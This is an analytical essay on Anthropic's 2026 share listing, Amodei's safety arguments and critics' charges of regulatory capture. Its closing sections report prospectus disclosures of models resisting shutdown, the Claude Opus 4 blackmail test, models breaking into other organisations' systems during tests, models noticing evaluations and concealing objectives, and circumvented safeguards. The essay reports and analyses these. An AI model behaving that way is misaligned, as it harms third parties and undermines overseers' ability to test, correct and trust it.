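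Some of what Amodei wrote in September would be odd advertising. A bank deciding whether to trust Claude with its accounts would not be reassured to read that nobody understands more than a tiny fraction of what goes on inside the model. His main example of dangerous behaviour, the break-in at Hugging Face, involved OpenAI's agents, so it didn't demonstrate Claude's abilities. But a rival's failure is a convenient example for a company that markets itself as the careful one.

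The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya thought investors would demand a substantial discount if the safety claims were true, Hürriyet Daily News reported. That makes the warnings a strange way to promote a share sale, unless Anthropic expected investors not to believe them. Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter Capital had invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, saw a "huge appetite to invest in the AI leaders". He stood to gain from that appetite, and his remark doesn't show whether those investors believed the warnings, dismissed them or thought the returns were worth the risk.

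Fortune (2026) made a milder version of the charge in January, about an earlier essay of Amodei's on the dangers of AI. The magazine took care not to call him insincere, but observed that what he thought humanity needed also fitted Anthropic's "existing brand positioning in the market". Its example was the constitution, a document of principles that Anthropic uses to train Claude. Amodei repeatedly cited the constitution as a protection against risks ranging from bioterrorism to a model escaping human control, and it is also one of the things that distinguish Claude from its competitors' models. If readers conclude that AI without good safeguards is dangerous, the company best known for safeguards looks like the sensible one to buy from.

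This version is convincing, but it doesn't discredit the warnings. Amodei can believe what he writes and also benefit from it, and neither fact settles whether the danger is real. His commercial interest is a reason to want evidence from people who don't share it. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could supply some if they are truly independent.

### Rules that suit the leader

Axios also predicted that Anthropic would be accused of proposing strict rules "to lock in its own dominance". This problem is usually called regulatory capture, in which rules meant to restrain an industry come to serve its established companies. Fixed costs are one way this happens. If outside testing of a new model cost $20 million, that could be a start-up's whole budget, while Anthropic took in more than 800 times that sum in the first half of 2026.

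The argument intensified in August, when the investor David Sacks said that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that license drivers and are notorious for their queues. In a reply on X reported by Fortune (2026), Amodei wrote that libertarians in Silicon Valley tend to assume that all regulation slows technology and ends in regulatory capture, while people outside that bubble see it as a restraint on corporate power. He thought both views too simple, because the effects of regulation depend on what it contains. He said Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI ...".

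Anthropic's proposal partly supports that reply. Amodei's June plan requires testing only above a set amount of computing power, so small start-ups would be exempt, and Anthropic would be among the first companies to face a blocked release. That does not fit the story of a large company using paperwork to hold back small competitors. Amodei's description fits less well for a well-funded newcomer about to train its first frontier model, which would have to build the testing teams and procedures that Anthropic already has while trying to catch up.

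Karpf argues that Amodei favours regulation only when it gives Anthropic an advantage over its competitors, and that he wants the government to impose on everyone the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. The proposed rules do match Anthropic's own practice, but a company that sincerely believed in outside testing would also adopt it first and then ask for a law. Anthropic's response to rules that would hurt it is better evidence of its motives. The charge of regulatory capture would be hard to rebut if its lobbyists fought a measure that bound Anthropic more tightly than its rivals, or pressed for a threshold just low enough to cover the next competitor. Support for a measure that took away Anthropic's lead would be strong evidence against the charge.

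### Who should set the pace?

Karpf's main objection would apply even if Amodei were entirely sincere. He believes Amodei has a conscience and means what he says, though he doesn't give Altman or Musk the same credit. He compares Amodei to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In his telling, it started with fine intentions and ended up justifying the purchase of a castle. He thinks Amodei's intentions will give way in the same manner, and that the proposals are "subject to revision if-and-when they get in Anthropic's way".

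February's retreat from the promise about safety measures gives this prediction some support. Karpf also quotes the writer SE Gyges on METR, the nonprofit that Amodei named as a possible evaluator. Gyges considers METR too small and too close to Anthropic, and says Anthropic could take away any authority METR had over it. Karpf's commercial argument is less exact. He credits Anthropic with two consecutive profitable quarters, but the figures the company later filed show an operating profit in only one of the first three quarters of the year. His claims that Anthropic was beating OpenAI and telling investors about a $30 trillion market are better supported.

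Amodei's earlier statements also count against Karpf's claim that he trusts the industry to regulate itself. According to Fortune, Amodei had said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with AI companies regulating themselves. In a June 2025 New York Times opinion article, he also criticised a Senate plan for a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules.

The remaining objection is still serious. A company that drafts the rules can influence them long before any official enforces them, and until governments act, the voluntary version is the only one in force. Karpf prefers an approach that doesn't start from the companies' proposals. He cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, who thinks the commission could enforce existing rules much more aggressively and hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause. An advantage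 of this approach is that it doesn't need AI companies' agreement. But liability works mainly by making companies pay after the harm, and no company could pay for the worst outcomes that Amodei and Hubinger describe. Someone has to be able to intervene before those happen, which again raises the question of who that should be.

The details of any eventual law will show how far Karpf is right. His fears will have come true if the companies choose and pay the people who set the limits, but not if a public body sets limits that Anthropic dislikes and Anthropic obeys them.

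### OpenAI's postponed listing

Critics who thought Anthropic was putting money first could compare it with OpenAI. In an interview with Fortune on 11 September, the day before Amodei's essay appeared, Altman called this "an ill-advised moment to go public", given everything that was happening with safety (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He ruled out a 2026 listing and said OpenAI first had to work out what safety and alignment would require, and how the industry and governments could work together. Fortune followed up with *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) and *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026), and added in the second headline that markets were not to blame.

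Anthropic looked bad by comparison, because the company founded to be the safer OpenAI was heading for the stock exchange while OpenAI held back, citing safety. But OpenAI had been moving towards a delay well before September. Ma recounts that on 25 June the New York Times reported OpenAI was leaning towards postponing its listing until 2027. A leading consideration then was the listing of SpaceX, which had raised $85 billion and whose shares had jumped, then quickly tumbled. Markets were volatile in June and remained so in September, as the war in Iran pushed up oil prices.

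The June report came out before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, and eleven weeks before the interview. Safety concerns may still have turned an inclination to postpone into a decision. But a company sacrifices much less by giving up a listing it already expected to postpone than by giving up one that was about to happen.

OpenAI may also have had a competitive reason to wait, since it had little to gain from selling its shares alongside a company with higher forecast revenue, although neither Altman nor the New York Times report gave such a reason. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, told the German broadcaster DW that Anthropic was "the better IPO story right now". Forecasts at the time put Anthropic's revenue for the year at $47 billion and OpenAI's at $30 billion, though OpenAI had raised $186 billion since its founding and Anthropic $127 billion.

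The delay did not slow OpenAI's research either. During the delay, OpenAI was in talks to raise private money at a valuation of at least $1.2 trillion, according to media reports that Hürriyet Daily News cited. OpenAI can buy the same chips with private money as with money from a listing, and it would be no safer if it stayed private and trained at full speed than if it listed and slowed down.

Staying private might protect the company's freedom to slow down later. Altman told Fortune that OpenAI has to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders", and said this was why it has a complicated structure, split between a nonprofit and a for-profit company. The Irish Times raised the same worry, and it is the best argument that the comparison offers against Anthropic's timing. But OpenAI already has shareholders who expect a return, and Altman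 was talking about listing in 2027, not staying private for good.

Amodei's warnings help Anthropic, and Altman's explanation for postponing OpenAI's share sale gave his company an honourable reason for a delay it was already considering, so readers have no obvious reason to trust one man more than the other. A change in how OpenAI builds its models would be better evidence of Altman's sincerity than the date of the share sale. Altman told staff that week that the company was considering slowing its most advanced work, according to a Bloomberg report that Ma cites, and he told Fortune that it had discussed pausing as its models reach new levels of capability. Either step could lose OpenAI customers and revenue, which the postponement did not.

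## Can a company make AI safer by building more powerful models?

A careful company that builds powerful models could in principle lower the total risk from AI, as long as its good influence on other developers outweighs the harm it does by speeding up the field. Amodei thinks Anthropic meets that condition and several of his critics disagree, but neither side has measured the two effects.

### What The Business Times found paradoxical

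On 1 October, The Business Times ran a Reuters report on the draft prospectus. The report describes a "central paradox" in which Anthropic says it must make AI more powerful to make it safer, although more powerful AI is more likely to act in unexpected or dangerous ways. It also describes related tensions. Anthropic holds that only AI can confront the threats AI poses. The company was offering part of itself to the public while arguing for concentrated control over it, and it wanted people to trust its leaders while warning of disaster from their products.

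Nearly all the evidence comes from the prospectus. Almost a third of the draft, which was about 300 pages long, covered risk factors, or what could harm the business or its shares. Anthropic used less than half as much space to describe what it does. The reporters compared its promises, such as that its AI could "transform every sector of the global economy", with the warning about existential risk. Margaret O'Mara, a historian of the technology industry at the University of Washington, told them that companies listing in the dotcom boom "could promise big, safe growth", whereas AI companies call their product both world-changing and dangerous.

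The risk section's page count proves little, because lawyers make these sections long to protect companies from lawsuits. People can also expect great benefits and great dangers from the same technology without contradiction, as they have long done with nuclear power. The claim that building more powerful models can make AI safer is more puzzling, and Anthropic had faced that puzzle well before the share sale. Early in 2026, a Wired article excerpted in Briefly's *The Only Thing Standing Between Humanity and AI Apocalypse Is ... Claude?* described Anthropic as the leader in research on how models go wrong, yet "pushing just as aggressively as its rivals" towards models that might be more dangerous.

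### Amodei's account of the race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) argues that the chance of an AI disaster depends on how developers build the technology and how societies govern it. He rejects the comparison to rolling dice, where the odds are fixed. He had made the same point at the Nasdaq opening bell, where NPR quoted him on the "gigantic difference" between paying little attention to safety and being obsessed with it. On this view, a company that makes better choices lowers the risk from its own models, and from other companies' models if they follow.

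The "race to the top" is Amodei's theory of why rivals would follow Anthropic's lead on safety. Rivals can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and detailed public analysis of the risks helps society oversee the industry. Responsible practices also attract talented people, which gives rivals a reason to adopt the same practices. When candidates join Anthropic because of one of its practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen a similar effect with customers and the media.

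Amodei also says the theory is not a plan to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. This rules out a common defence of Anthropic, that the company has to win and everything else follows from that.

He then says the strategy works better for the leading company, which can do more to raise other companies' standards, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In a footnote he adds that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. These two remarks clarify the dispute more than the list of paradoxes does, because they show that Anthropic would have to weigh its good influence against the effect of speeding up the field.

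### The argument in steps

Amodei's essays and Anthropic's other statements contain a longer argument for taking part in frontier development. It runs as follows:

1. Others will build powerful AI whether or not Anthropic does.
2. Safety researchers need frontier models to work on.
3. Commercial success pays for those models and for the research.
4. A leading company can influence its rivals and governments.
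5. So the total risk from AI is lower if Anthropic takes part.

The conclusion does not follow from the four statements before it. Even if all four are true, Anthropic could still add more risk by speeding up AI development than it removes through its influence.

### Would others build it anyway?

Anthropic's early history supports the claim that other companies would go ahead even if Anthropic held back. The company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. That did not prevent a commercial race, which began that November when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

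Amodei's larger worry is about governments. In September he wrote that declining to build AI "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In a policy paper on AI leadership, Anthropic likewise hoped that democracies would gain a "commanding lead" over China by 2028. This is an argument for keeping American companies ahead, but a much weaker one for Anthropic in particular, because OpenAI and Google would still be building frontier models in the United States if Anthropic had never existed.

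Karpf disputes the premise, writing that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable". He thinks technologies follow the money and regulation can change where the money is. The newsletter Memorandum raises a related objection to Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise of a unilateral pause. It argues that everyone in an arms race says stopping alone would only change who leads.

Each company can be right that the others will build more powerful models anyway. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all expect the others to continue, none has a reason to stop, even if all three would prefer a slower race. The premise therefore holds for a company acting alone, but may fail if several act together. Amodei seems to accept this, since his three-step plan is an attempt to get them to do so. But if coordination is possible, Anthropic should be trying to end this situation rather than treating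 it as a lasting justification for taking part.

Acting alone is also less futile than the premise implies. Anthropic has since delayed some training, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, so a company can evidently slow down somewhat and still compete.

The argument also depends on rivals being less careful than Anthropic, because otherwise it would matter little who led. The evidence for this is mixed. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). It also decided to limit the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers at first. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) contrasted that decision with Anthropic's pursuit of customers the same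 week.

Anthropic had restricted a model in a similar way in the spring, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations for defensive security work. Admirers of Anthropic can say that OpenAI copied it, which would show that Anthropic influences its rivals. Critics can reply that OpenAI didn't need Anthropic's example to be careful, since it had held back its GPT-2 model in 2019, when Amodei still worked there.

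### Does safety research need frontier models?

Some safety research requires powerful models, as Amodei's comparison of the 2023 models to bacteria implies. To study why an AI agent attacks a computer it had no reason to touch, researchers need an agent capable of such an attack. Capable models are also useful for defence. The organisations that received Mythos Preview could use it to look for weaknesses in their own software before attackers had a comparable tool.

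But researchers can study a frontier model that their employer didn't build, as Amodei's embedded evaluators would. If the arrangement works, a safety organisation could do much of its research inside OpenAI or Google without training a rival model. The host company would control the researchers' access, though. A safety team with its own frontier model can study it without a competitor's permission, and can also change how the next one is trained.

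Even a team that needs its own model doesn't need to build the best one in the world or sell it. A lab a few months behind the leader could probably study most of the same behaviour, so the need for frontier models is a good reason to be near the frontier but not to push it forward. A company can also do research on a model before selling it, as Anthropic did with the first Claude in 2022.

### Does commercial success pay for safety?

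The premise is true in the sense that frontier models are too expensive for almost any charity or university, and investors and customers have given Anthropic the money to build them.

It is unclear how much of the money goes to safety work. Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing the risks and informing the public about them, but he gave no percentage. Spending a fixed share on safety also doesn't change the balance between safety and capability as the budget grows. If a company always spends a tenth of its research budget on safety and the budget grows tenfold, safety researchers get ten times as much money, but so do the people making the models more powerful.

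Commercial success also brings Anthropic obligations, mainly its bills for computing power. The technology blogger Gruber (2026) exaggerates in *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy* when he concludes that the share sale makes sense only to someone who expects Anthropic to win a race to superintelligence outright. A company with $17 billion in quarterly revenue can be worth a great deal as one of several successful competitors.

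Gruber's point still complicates Amodei's footnote. The race to the top may work even if Anthropic is in second place, but investors who bought shares expecting it to lead would lose money if it settled for second. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as tying the company's commercial survival to AI that improves itself, which would make second place even harder to accept.

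Amodei replies that Anthropic has many times given up revenue, or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead, for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when doing so hurts it in the near term. He adds that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes circumstances leave it little choice. That record is better than a company motivated only by profit would have, but it doesn't show what Anthropic will choose next, when much more money will be at stake.

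### Do rivals follow?

Anthropic's best example is its responsible scaling policy. The company published the first version in September 2023, when investors valued it at about $4 billion, and *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* credits it with having "more or less invented a genre". Under such a policy, a company might promise not to release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until it has tested safeguards against that use.

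OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both resemble Anthropic's policy, but Dubach cautions in *Two Anthropics* that the companies may have developed similar ideas in parallel. The British government had prompted all three by asking leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Anthropic's policy came first, which makes its influence plausible but doesn't show how much later or weaker the other two would have been without it.

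The Business Times reports, in a caption to a related opinion article, that nine of the 12 leading AI companies set thresholds for when a model calls for caution and then moved them as competition grew. Anthropic loosened its policy in February. If rivals copy a leader's stricter rules, they may well copy its looser ones too, and nothing in Amodei's theory suggests otherwise.

In a more recent case, Altman matched Amodei's commitment to embedded evaluators the same day, so Anthropic may have turned a discussion already under way at OpenAI into a public promise. That would be real influence, though less than the timing alone suggests.

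Mowshowitz likes the recruiting mechanism but sees a flaw in it. People who want a job at Anthropic have to fit its culture, so they may praise a practice they don't much care about, and rivals will then overestimate how much the practice appeals to recruits. The mechanism also depends on Anthropic's reputation among people who care about safety. Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that by late November the company was losing some of the allies who had helped create that reputation. If people who care about safety stop wanting to work at Anthropic, rivals will have one less reason to copy it.

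Dubach adds that rivals have less incentive to imitate Anthropic as it becomes a stronger competitor. Amodei expects the opposite, that a leading company has more influence on its rivals. Both could be right about different practices. A competitor losing customers to Claude will quickly copy whatever wins those customers, but it is unlikely to start with safety practices that delay releases.

### Do governments listen?

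Building a frontier model let Anthropic demonstrate the risks it warns about. In his June essay Amodei called the evidence of AI's power and risks "undeniable", and his main example was Mythos Preview, which showed that frontier models threaten cybersecurity. A think tank could only have predicted that threat. Being a frontier developer also helps a company gather signatures. According to Clark, chief scientists and co-founders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the July letter on pacing. The White House's Accord on Super Intelligence followed Amodei's September essay, and he credits it with recommending steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry.

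A company can also use its influence to weaken a law. In *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, Lansing (2026) recalls that Anthropic opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and later endorsed SB 53, which Lansing considers far weaker. However, after legislators amended SB 1047, Anthropic told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Its earlier objections still helped to soften the bill, and whether readers think that made AI safer will depend on what they thought of the original version.

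Anthropic's safety positions can also make officials hostile. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that the company warned investors that these positions could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action." A government that dislikes Anthropic may do less about the risks it warns of, so some of the company's lobbying could work against its aims.

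### Does competition cancel the gains?

Part of the case against Anthropic's strategy comes from its own paper on 2028. As summarised by gu-log (2026), Anthropic argues that if American and Chinese developers are nearly level, both will feel pressure to release models sooner and test them less, and governments will hesitate to impose strict rules. This argument is sensible, and it should also apply to races between American companies. Anthropic made the race for the lead closer by catching up with OpenAI, which by Anthropic's own reasoning would have put pressure on safety work at both companies.

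Anthropic could answer that two American rivals, unlike an American and a Chinese company, are subject to the same laws, hire from the same pool of researchers and can make agreements with each other. These differences make a race between American companies easier to manage, but they don't remove the pressure to compete.

The events of June are consistent with this worry. Within about two weeks, both companies warned that AI was advancing faster than people's ability to control it, released their most powerful models yet, gave developers free tools to win their business, and filed confidentially to go public, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. The timing doesn't prove that either company launched early because of the other. Proving that would require the original launch schedules, or messages showing that executives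 moved a date forward after hearing about a rival's plans.

Mowshowitz makes the broadest version of the objection. He says that Anthropic is running both a race to superintelligence and a race to the top, and that it draws others into both. He considers even Anthropic's safety practices woefully inadequate, so he thinks rivals who copied all of them would still be unsafe, and would reach dangerous systems sooner. The trade-off looks much better to someone who thinks, as Amodei does, that good engineering and moderate caution can make the risks very small. This is probably their deepest disagreement, and counting the policies that rivals have copied won't resolve it.

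### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that without Anthropic the AI industry would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If Anthropic's practices, including the ones rivals copy, cut that risk by 20%, it falls to 8%. But if Anthropic's presence also makes everyone move faster, and the lost time raises the risk by 25%, it returns to 10%. These two effects cancel out whatever the starting risk, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.

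More generally, let *b* be the share of risk that the practices remove and *a* the proportion that acceleration adds. Taking part lowers the total risk only if (1 − *b*)(1 + *a*) is less than 1, so *a* must be smaller than *b*/(1 − *b*). When *b* is 20%, *a* must be below 25%. If acceleration adds only 10%, the risk falls from 10% to 8.8% and Anthropic has done some good. If it adds 40%, the risk rises to 11.2%, and the world would have been safer without the company, despite its safety practices.

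The same calculation can compare first place with second. Suppose that in second place Anthropic had less influence, so its practices cut the risk by 15% instead of 20%, but it accelerated the field by only 5%. The risk would then be about 8.9%, lower than if Anthropic led or stayed out. These numbers are invented too, but Amodei accepts that a company in second place would have less influence and accelerate the field less. He doesn't argue in his essay that a leader's extra influence is worth the extra speed, and Mowshowitz is right to press him on it.

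The arithmetic treats the two effects as independent, but they may not be. When models improve faster, rivals have less time to adopt a safety practice before they need it, so acceleration could reduce the benefit as well as offset it.

### Why nobody has measured either number

Measuring the benefit would require knowing how dangerous AI would be without Anthropic. Aviation regulators can compare accident rates before and after a new rule, but AI has caused no catastrophe of the kind Amodei fears, so there is no rate to compare. Researchers can count how many companies have published a scaling policy, but they can't calculate from that how much risk the policies remove, especially when companies keep revising them.

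Acceleration is somewhat easier to study. Economists could examine how OpenAI and Google changed their spending and launch dates in response to Claude, and might estimate how many months Anthropic brought capabilities forward. They would still have to work out how much risk each month of acceleration adds.

In arguing for pacing AI development, Amodei places a high value on an extra year or two. If he is right, a company that hastened dangerous capabilities by even a few months would need a lot of good influence to make up for it. His defenders can reply that OpenAI and Google had the money and chips to go nearly as fast without Anthropic, so Anthropic may have sped up development by only weeks. The public evidence doesn't settle whether the effect was closer to months or weeks.

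### A paradox or a bet?

Anthropic's argument is an empirical bet. It isn't a paradox, because a powerful model can be more dangerous than a weak one while the industry as a whole is safer for having a careful company in it. Similarly, foresters light controlled fires, which are dangerous, to prevent larger ones. Whether this reduces the total damage in a particular forest is a question of fact.

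Claude's constitution, in a passage that Lansing quotes, also denies any contradiction and describes Anthropic's strategy as "a calculated bet". The strategy is a bet, but calling it calculated is generous because the company has published no estimate of either quantity in the calculation. Foresters can count burnt acres afterwards and change their methods, but Dubach thinks the claim that rivals copy Anthropic is hard to disprove.

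Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody can build AI safely. He doesn't say what evidence would persuade him. The condition also leaves out his critics' main worry, which is that safe AI could be achievable and Anthropic could still be making it less likely by pushing everyone to move faster.

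## What did the prospectus tell investors about safety?

In its prospectus, Anthropic told investors that AI could be catastrophic for humanity, that its own models had tried to resist shutdown and had broken into other organisations' computers, and that its safeguards were incomplete. It also described AI that helps build better AI as essential to its business. It was much vaguer about how likely it thinks a catastrophe is and how much revenue it would give up to prevent one.

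### Why companies warn their own investors

SEC rules require a company to describe the main risks of buying its shares, and discourage warnings so general that any company could give them. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, people who bought shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement contained a false statement about something important or left out a fact they needed. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

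Suppose that a year after the listing, a Claude model breaks into a hospital's computers and Anthropic's shares fall from $83 to $50. If a court finds that the company knew its models did such things and left this out of the prospectus, buyers could claim the $33 they lost on each share. The claims would total about $37 billion if everyone who bought in the offering joined. If the prospectus had warned buyers, their case would be weak. Courts also tend to forgive an optimistic forecast that turns out wrong if specific warnings came with it.

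Adding a warning carries very little legal risk by comparison, because investors don't sue when a danger turns out smaller than the company said. Lawyers therefore include almost every danger they can think of. They write "could" in a risk factor when they consider something possible, so the word is weak evidence of how likely the company's leaders think it is.

A commentary on the website The State of AI gives these warnings more weight, arguing that Anthropic used to lose little by talking about existential risk, because such talk set it apart as the careful company, whereas a risk factor is a legal representation to people deciding whether to buy the stock. But the threat of a lawsuit mostly deters a company from disclosing too little, so Anthropic had good reason to mention human extinction and very little reason to avoid exaggerating the risk.

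Statements about past events are more informative than warnings about what might happen. Some courts have let investors sue companies that described a risk as hypothetical after it had already happened, so when something has occurred, careful lawyers write that it "has happened and may happen again." Where Anthropic used that wording, it was admitting that the event had occurred.

### Does risk fill a third of the document?

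Reuters reported that nearly a third of the draft covered risk, and the same is true of the public filing if the pages at the back are excluded. The risk section runs from page 26 to page 120 (Carpenter, 2026, *AI’s exciting investment opportunity*). *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) counts 94 pages out of roughly 300, or 31%. The share falls to 28% with the 338-page total in Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), and to 22% with Carpenter's total of 420. The longer totals probably include financial statements and other material after the main text.

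The draft had about 80 pages of risk factors in a main body of 261, according to the Reuters story in The Straits Times. So the risk section grew by about 14 pages before publication, but its share of the document stayed almost the same. SpaceX had devoted 38 of its 277 pages, or 14%, to risk factors.

*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compares the word counts of companies' risk sections. Anthropic's has 69,800 words, more than four times Meta's 15,600. But Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, used 50,400, so a long risk section does not by itself show that a company's product is dangerous.

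Most of those pages do not concern AI escaping control. Huxiu finds nine risk items on safety, six of them about AI itself, including weapons development, cyberattacks, autonomous behaviour and recursive self-improvement. *Anthropic’s S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom* (Garfinkle, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that it might fail to hire and motivate good salespeople. The article counts more than 580 uses of "compute" and calls the filing a story about the cost of computing power. *Anthropic’s IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) counts 135 uses of "harm" or "harmful".

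### The mission in the sales pitch

The prospectus presents Anthropic's mission before the warnings. On the cover, Anthropic describes its legal form as consistent with a commitment to AI safety and responsibility. The main text opens by calling AI one of the most consequential technologies in history. Anthropic writes that AI, if managed well, could speed up science and economic growth and bring cures for major diseases within reach. The company expects AI to change the economy more than industrialisation, electricity, semiconductors or the internet did.

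In a letter, the founders suggest that AI could cure cancer, Alzheimer's disease and the major infectious diseases, and report that Claude has already helped discover a molecular machine that might become a gene-editing tool. They also warn that people could use AI to design biological weapons, that AI could disrupt the economy more than earlier technologies did, and that authoritarian governments could use it to make themselves harder to remove.

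In the letter, quoted in *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026), the founders write that AI has unusually large externalities, which are benefits and harms that fall on people who neither sell nor buy the product. If someone uses an AI model to attack a water company, for instance, the town loses its water but the model's developer may lose nothing. The founders admit that cultivating the benefits and defending against the harms is "to some degree in tension with the natural incentives of a for-profit ...".

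The press had made much the same complaint in September. Founders trying to sell shares have little reason to agree with it unless they believe it. But the admission also helped them justify giving the new stockholders so little say, because they added that the work was in tension with the usual governance of listed companies too.

On page 7, under the heading "The Importance of Safety and Ethical Behavior", Anthropic warns that AI could concentrate wealth and power and destabilise the geopolitical order. It also warns that misaligned systems could corrupt institutions' decisions, or do large-scale harm in ways their users can't see or understand. Carpenter found the same passage on page 186. Both pages are outside the risk section, so the company had more freedom in how it described itself. The passage is therefore better evidence of what Anthropic wants investors to think about than the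 same words in the risk section would be.

News outlets covered this material differently. CBS News put the company's promise in its headline, *Anthropic files for IPO, touting AI's ability to "improve how humans live"*, while PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026) paired the filing with Amodei's warning of existential risk and his September call to slow down. Garfinkle compares the document to a Rorschach test, in which people see what they are inclined to see.

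### "Catastrophic or existential risks to humanity"

On 10 September, more than six weeks before the filing became public, Semafor asked in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) how the Wilson Sonsini lawyers working on Anthropic's listing would word the end of civilisation as a risk factor. They attributed the warning to people inside and outside the company: "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", as well as by regulators, policymakers and others in the industry, that sufficiently advanced AI could pose such a risk without proper safeguards. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) prints the sentence in full. The prospectus adds that the danger is greatest if the systems are misused, turned into weapons or copied, or if they operate with a high degree of autonomy.

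The sentence presents as fact only that people have worried, which anyone who followed Anthropic already knew. It describes the danger itself as a possibility and gives no probability. According to Nolan, Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. A buyer who relied on this sentence would not learn of the chief executive's estimate.

Anthropic is more direct in the next part of the passage, where it says in its own voice that there is a risk of advanced systems taking harmful actions "independently and at scale without human intervention". It gives three possible causes: the systems' aims might not match human intentions, developers might specify an objective wrongly, or the systems might act to preserve themselves.

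Anthropic writes in the prospectus that its most capable models "have demonstrated" capabilities that could meaningfully help people trying to make chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons. It says it expects future models to do the same.

The company also warns that it may be impossible to insure against a catastrophe. In the passage Nolan quotes, it says the harm could be too large for any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", to cover. Insurers can cover house fires because only a few customers claim in any one year. They can't spread the cost of an event that harms everybody at once. Anthropic's stockholders couldn't either, because their other investments would presumably suffer too.

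### Models that resist shutdown and notice tests

Investors can learn more from the filing's account of how models have already behaved than from its warning about extinction. Anthropic writes that models "including our own" have shown self-preserving behaviour, such as trying to resist shutdown and to conceal or manipulate information. They have also produced output that people could interpret as coercive or deceptive. Mills reports that some of this behaviour resembled blackmail.

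*Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes The Register's summary that the models "could blackmail humans". Anthropic stated more firmly that blackmail had happened, though it was more cautious about what the models intended. In one example Anthropic described in 2025, a test set in a fictional company, Claude Opus 4 learned that a newer model was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair. No real person was at risk, and the researchers had designed the situation to leave the model few other options.

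Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Mills reports that in one case a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more login details, changed system settings and opened somebody's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to escape oversight.

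That finding is only partly reassuring. OpenAI's agents were also pursuing a narrow testing goal when they broke into Hugging Face. A model that breaks into a stranger's computer to help with its assigned task may be easier to correct than one with hidden aims, but the stranger suffers the same harm.

Testing may also become less reliable. In the draft, Anthropic called models' possible awareness of its tests "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". A model that recognises a test could behave safely during it but less safely at other times. The draft also warned that models sometimes develop unexpected abilities in training, and that Anthropic might discover these abilities only after it has released the models and serious incidents have occurred.

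In the public filing, Anthropic added that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. It said its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". It also warned that models working on their own might soon do too much for human reviewers to keep up. Anthropic relies on such tests and reviews to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell, so its other safety assurances would be weaker if these became less reliable.

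Anthropic has safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour. Huxiu reports that the filing cites the company's responsible scaling policy and a plan called the Frontier Safety Roadmap. But Anthropic concedes that its safeguards "are incomplete", may be out of date, and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented".

### What safety costs

According to Reuters, Anthropic wrote in the draft that the returns on its safety spending were unclear. It called the work "resource-intensive" and said safety competes with computing power and expensive researchers for limited funds. The draft gave no figure for safety spending, but earlier in September Anthropic had said that safety work used about 6% of its research computing power in a sample week in July.

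Garfinkle reports that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion on computing power for model research and development in the first half of 2026. If the week in July was typical, safety work accounted for 6% of that, or around $580 million, which is less than a fifth of the more than $3 billion the company spent on marketing over the same period. The estimate leaves out salaries, and another company might divide the total differently because some research improves both safety and capability. Even so, 6% is hard to reconcile with the "substantial fraction" of Anthropic's efforts that Amodei had claimed in September.

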